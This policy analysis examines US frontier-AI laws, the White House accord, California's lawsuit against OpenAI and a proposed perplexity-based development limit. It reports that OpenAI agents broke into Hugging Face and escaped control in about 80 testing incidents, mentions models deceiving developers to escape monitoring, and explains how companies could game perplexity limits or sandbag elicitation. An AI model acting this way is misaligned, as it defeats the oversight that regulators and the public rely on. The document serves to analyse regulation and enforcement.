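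New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that removed the ban, cut the fines by 90% and brought most of the text into line with SB 53.

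New York is still stricter than California in some ways. Companies will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send DIGIT, a new office in the state's financial regulator, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments every three months. Anyone may report a suspected incident to the office, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). A research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks and test models independently, and a similar Illinois law starting the same day adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

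State officials may learn more by comparing what companies tell them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would make it easier to catch a company that told two states different things about the same model.

Both states may miss important models because they define a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it. New York counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original training, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26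 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If Anthropic counts operations as New York does, the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model doesn't cover those releases. Anthropic publishes system cards for its main models anyway, but a less willing developer with equally efficient methods wouldn't have to. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and should cover far more of these models.

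### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to receive the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

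The accord is voluntary, like the model reviews under Executive Order 14409. It doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose ones that suit it. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from careless auditors, but the accord doesn't create one. The accord also doesn't cover every large American developer. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

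The signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 they are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

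Journalists will be able to find out in January whether each company has hired an auditor. It will be much harder to learn what the auditor saw, because under the accord the audit reports go to the board and don't have to be published. The accord could still gain some legal force indirectly, because a company that falsely tells the public it is complying may be deceiving its customers, and state attorneys general can already sue over deception.

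### Complaints, lawsuits and fines so far

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cyber risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place.

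OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the report published with the model. A lawyer at Encode, another advocacy group, didn't find the original wording ambiguous. If a company can interpret its own plan on the day it releases a model, the state can enforce little of that plan.

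The allegation was made, but no violation has been confirmed. Nolan reported that California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no fine or lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public since.

A much larger case followed on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

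Some of the incidents may have been trivial, which could innocently explain part of that gap. The 80 incidents are cases OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and pointed to the detailed reports it had published since July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

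Bonta's two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, are based on general laws much older than SB 53. Breaches of SB 53 could still come up, because California's Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful" business practice. But the definitions in SB 53 may explain why Bonta relied on older laws. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that most of the 80 incidents fit neither description, so it had no duty to report them within 15 days.

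Other states have also used general powers. Florida sued OpenAI in June for deceptive practices, in a case about harm to ChatGPT users (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida Attorney General's Office). After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states jointly demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office).

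New York can't yet penalise anyone under the RAISE Act, although its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The first deadlines in the White House accord haven't passed, and missing them would carry no fine.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, and the Trump administration has wanted to pre-empt state AI laws for a year. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states whose laws were "onerous". The White House released a plan for legislation in March 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC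 Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. But pressure can work without a statute, as it did in Colorado, which replaced its AI law with a weaker version before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

The FRONTIER Act in the House threatens SB 53 and the RAISE Act more directly than any other bill. As introduced, it would bar new state obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which both laws cover. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the bill, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Democrats won both chambers in November, so her version has better prospects in the new Congress.

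Senate negotiators were considering a bigger exchange in September. Their draft would override state AI laws but let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Another House draft would require developers to have a licensed auditor but, according to Transformer, wouldn't make them follow the auditor's recommendations. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that there was still no comprehensive federal law on 2 December. SB 53 therefore stands, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on schedule.

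### Which claims a regulator can check

A regulator can easily check that a report exists. DIGIT could look for reports on every registered company's website in an afternoon. It could also check for required headings, much as researchers do when they grade reports against the STREAM standard.

Regulators need access to check whether a company's report is true. If a report says that a model scored 37% on a hacking test, a regulator can't tell from the report alone how many set-ups the company tried. California learned about the 80 incidents because it had opened an investigation and served a subpoena, and Bonta's office says OpenAI still hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Some companies disclosed agents' escapes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters'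 *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. An investigation that starts after an accident is a poor substitute for routine inspection, because the model has usually been in use for months by then.

The hardest claim to check is that a model lacks an ability, since someone may later reveal it with a better prompt or more computing power. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex depends on such a claim. The company said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts agreed, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure the ability.

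Enforcement in such a case depends largely on who has the burden of proof. If California had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous, it would need the model, a skilled team and a test that OpenAI says doesn't exist. Even then, OpenAI could answer that its statement was reasonable at the time. If OpenAI had to show that the model was not autonomous, it might never be able to release anything. Lawmakers can avoid this choice by regulating how companies test their models instead of what they conclude. They could require a set number of attempts, a minimum token budget and a second team that tries to raise the score, all of which an inspector can verify from records. The EU's code partly does this by requiring serious elicitation, but companies can still argue about how much is enough.

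### Whether the fines deter

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it loses. If the gain is *G*, the fine is *F* and the chance of having to pay it is *p*, the fine deters only when

*pF* > *G*

A hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual revenue avoids a two-week launch delay by leaving a bad result out of its report. If each week is worth $5 million in profit, a little over 1% of the company's average weekly revenue, *G* is $10 million. The table uses the highest fine each law allows for a single violation.

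| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | Impossible, even at 100% |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | Impossible |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | Impossible |
| RAISE Act as first passed, later violation | $30 million | 33% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 1.7% |

The chance of paying a fine is likely to be small. Suppose a regulator looks closely at a quarter of reports, spots half of the false ones it looks at, and wins half of its cases. Then *p* is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. At that rate, SB 53 deters only breaches that gain a company less than about $62,500, while the EU's maximum fine deters those that gain it up to $37.5 million. California could deter larger breaches by charging many violations at once, but it would need about 160 to match a $10 million gain. The Commission will probably fine most offenders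 far less than the maximum.

The calculation is different for a company that publishes nothing. The regulator will almost certainly notice, so *p* is close to one, and the company saves perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars in staff time. A $1 million fine is enough to deter that. The two state laws should therefore be good at getting companies to publish reports, but less good at making the reports true.

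In the OpenAI case, California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. It could be far higher, because California courts have sometimes counted every misleading message or every misled customer as a separate violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. That adds the gain itself to the penalty, and the condition becomes

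*p*(*F* + *G*) > *G*

With a fine *F* of $400,000 and a gain *G* of $10 million, the probability *p* of being caught still has to exceed 96% to make breaking the rule unprofitable on average. Taking back the profits only returns a company to where it started, so it barely deters a company that expects to avoid being caught most of the time.

This calculation leaves out some of the strongest pressures on a company. A court can order it to change how it tests models, customers and staff can leave, and a scandal may lead to stricter laws. OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development for weeks without being fined. The calculation also assumes that companies weigh the consequences of misreporting, but some errors in their reports come from haste or faulty software. A larger fine reduces those errors only if it leads managers to spend more time checking.

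### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

If it is hard to prove that an AI lacks a dangerous ability, regulators could instead limit something easier to measure. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until they reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with 'perplexity' as key safety metric*. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman repeated the idea on 30 November, in a proposal for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

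Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the *n* tokens that really came next the probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *q*₁ + … + ln *q*ₙ) / *n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options. Lower scores are better.

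The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's own published scores. The last column below converts them into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
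| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further major new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Perplexity has two advantages. Models reach the top of most benchmarks within a year or two, but they can keep improving their predictions for much longer. A developer can also measure perplexity during training, before releasing anything or choosing any prompts.

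Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses of perplexity as a measure, according to Mint's *Explained*. It doesn't correspond to any task people care about, nobody knows how low it can go, and different companies measure it on different text. OpenAI measured it on its own private code, which rivals can't test their models on. Most importantly, training a model to reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without lowering its perplexity.

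Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the logarithms add up to 1,000 for both. If one model splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.8. That 0.2 difference is nearly as large as the 0.23 between GPT-3.5 and the OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems. This problem, at least, can be solved. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* does so by adjusting every model's score to the same token count.

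Kaplan replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Anthropic has reason to resist a measure chosen by its competitor OpenAI, but Pachocki had already conceded the first objection, and the other two follow from how the measure works.

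Until now OpenAI has used perplexity mainly to guide its own training, so a misleading score would have hurt only OpenAI. Under a limit based on perplexity, a company would gain from a worse score. To cheat on an ordinary benchmark, a company has to make its model look better than it is, which takes some effort, but making a model look worse is much easier.

A company could make a model look weaker by blending its predictions, nine parts to one, with a guess spread evenly over all possible tokens. This multiplies the probability of each correct token by about 0.9 and adds about 0.105 to the log-perplexity. A model at 0.69, inside the range where OpenAI expects major new abilities, would then score about 0.80. The model's ranking of possible tokens wouldn't change, so the company could remove the blend after the test and lose nothing. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026)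 argues that even for models that haven't been altered this way, perplexity rewards confidence as well as accuracy and doesn't always favour the more accurate model.

An inspector who could run the raw model on fresh text would probably catch that trick, because rescaling the probabilities would improve the score suspiciously. The inspector would find it harder to object if a company stopped the first stage of training just above the perplexity limit and used the savings for reinforcement learning. The company would have obeyed the rule, but its model might be as capable as the one the rule was meant to prevent. As companies shifted their effort to improvements that perplexity doesn't measure, it would become a worse guide to capability, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

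Pachocki's "other measurements" could cover reasoning, but they would probably test what the model can do with tools and a computing budget. A company near the limit would then have a reason to elicit the model's abilities poorly, and an inspector would have to redo the elicitation to find out whether it had. None of the American rules gives anyone the routine access needed for that.
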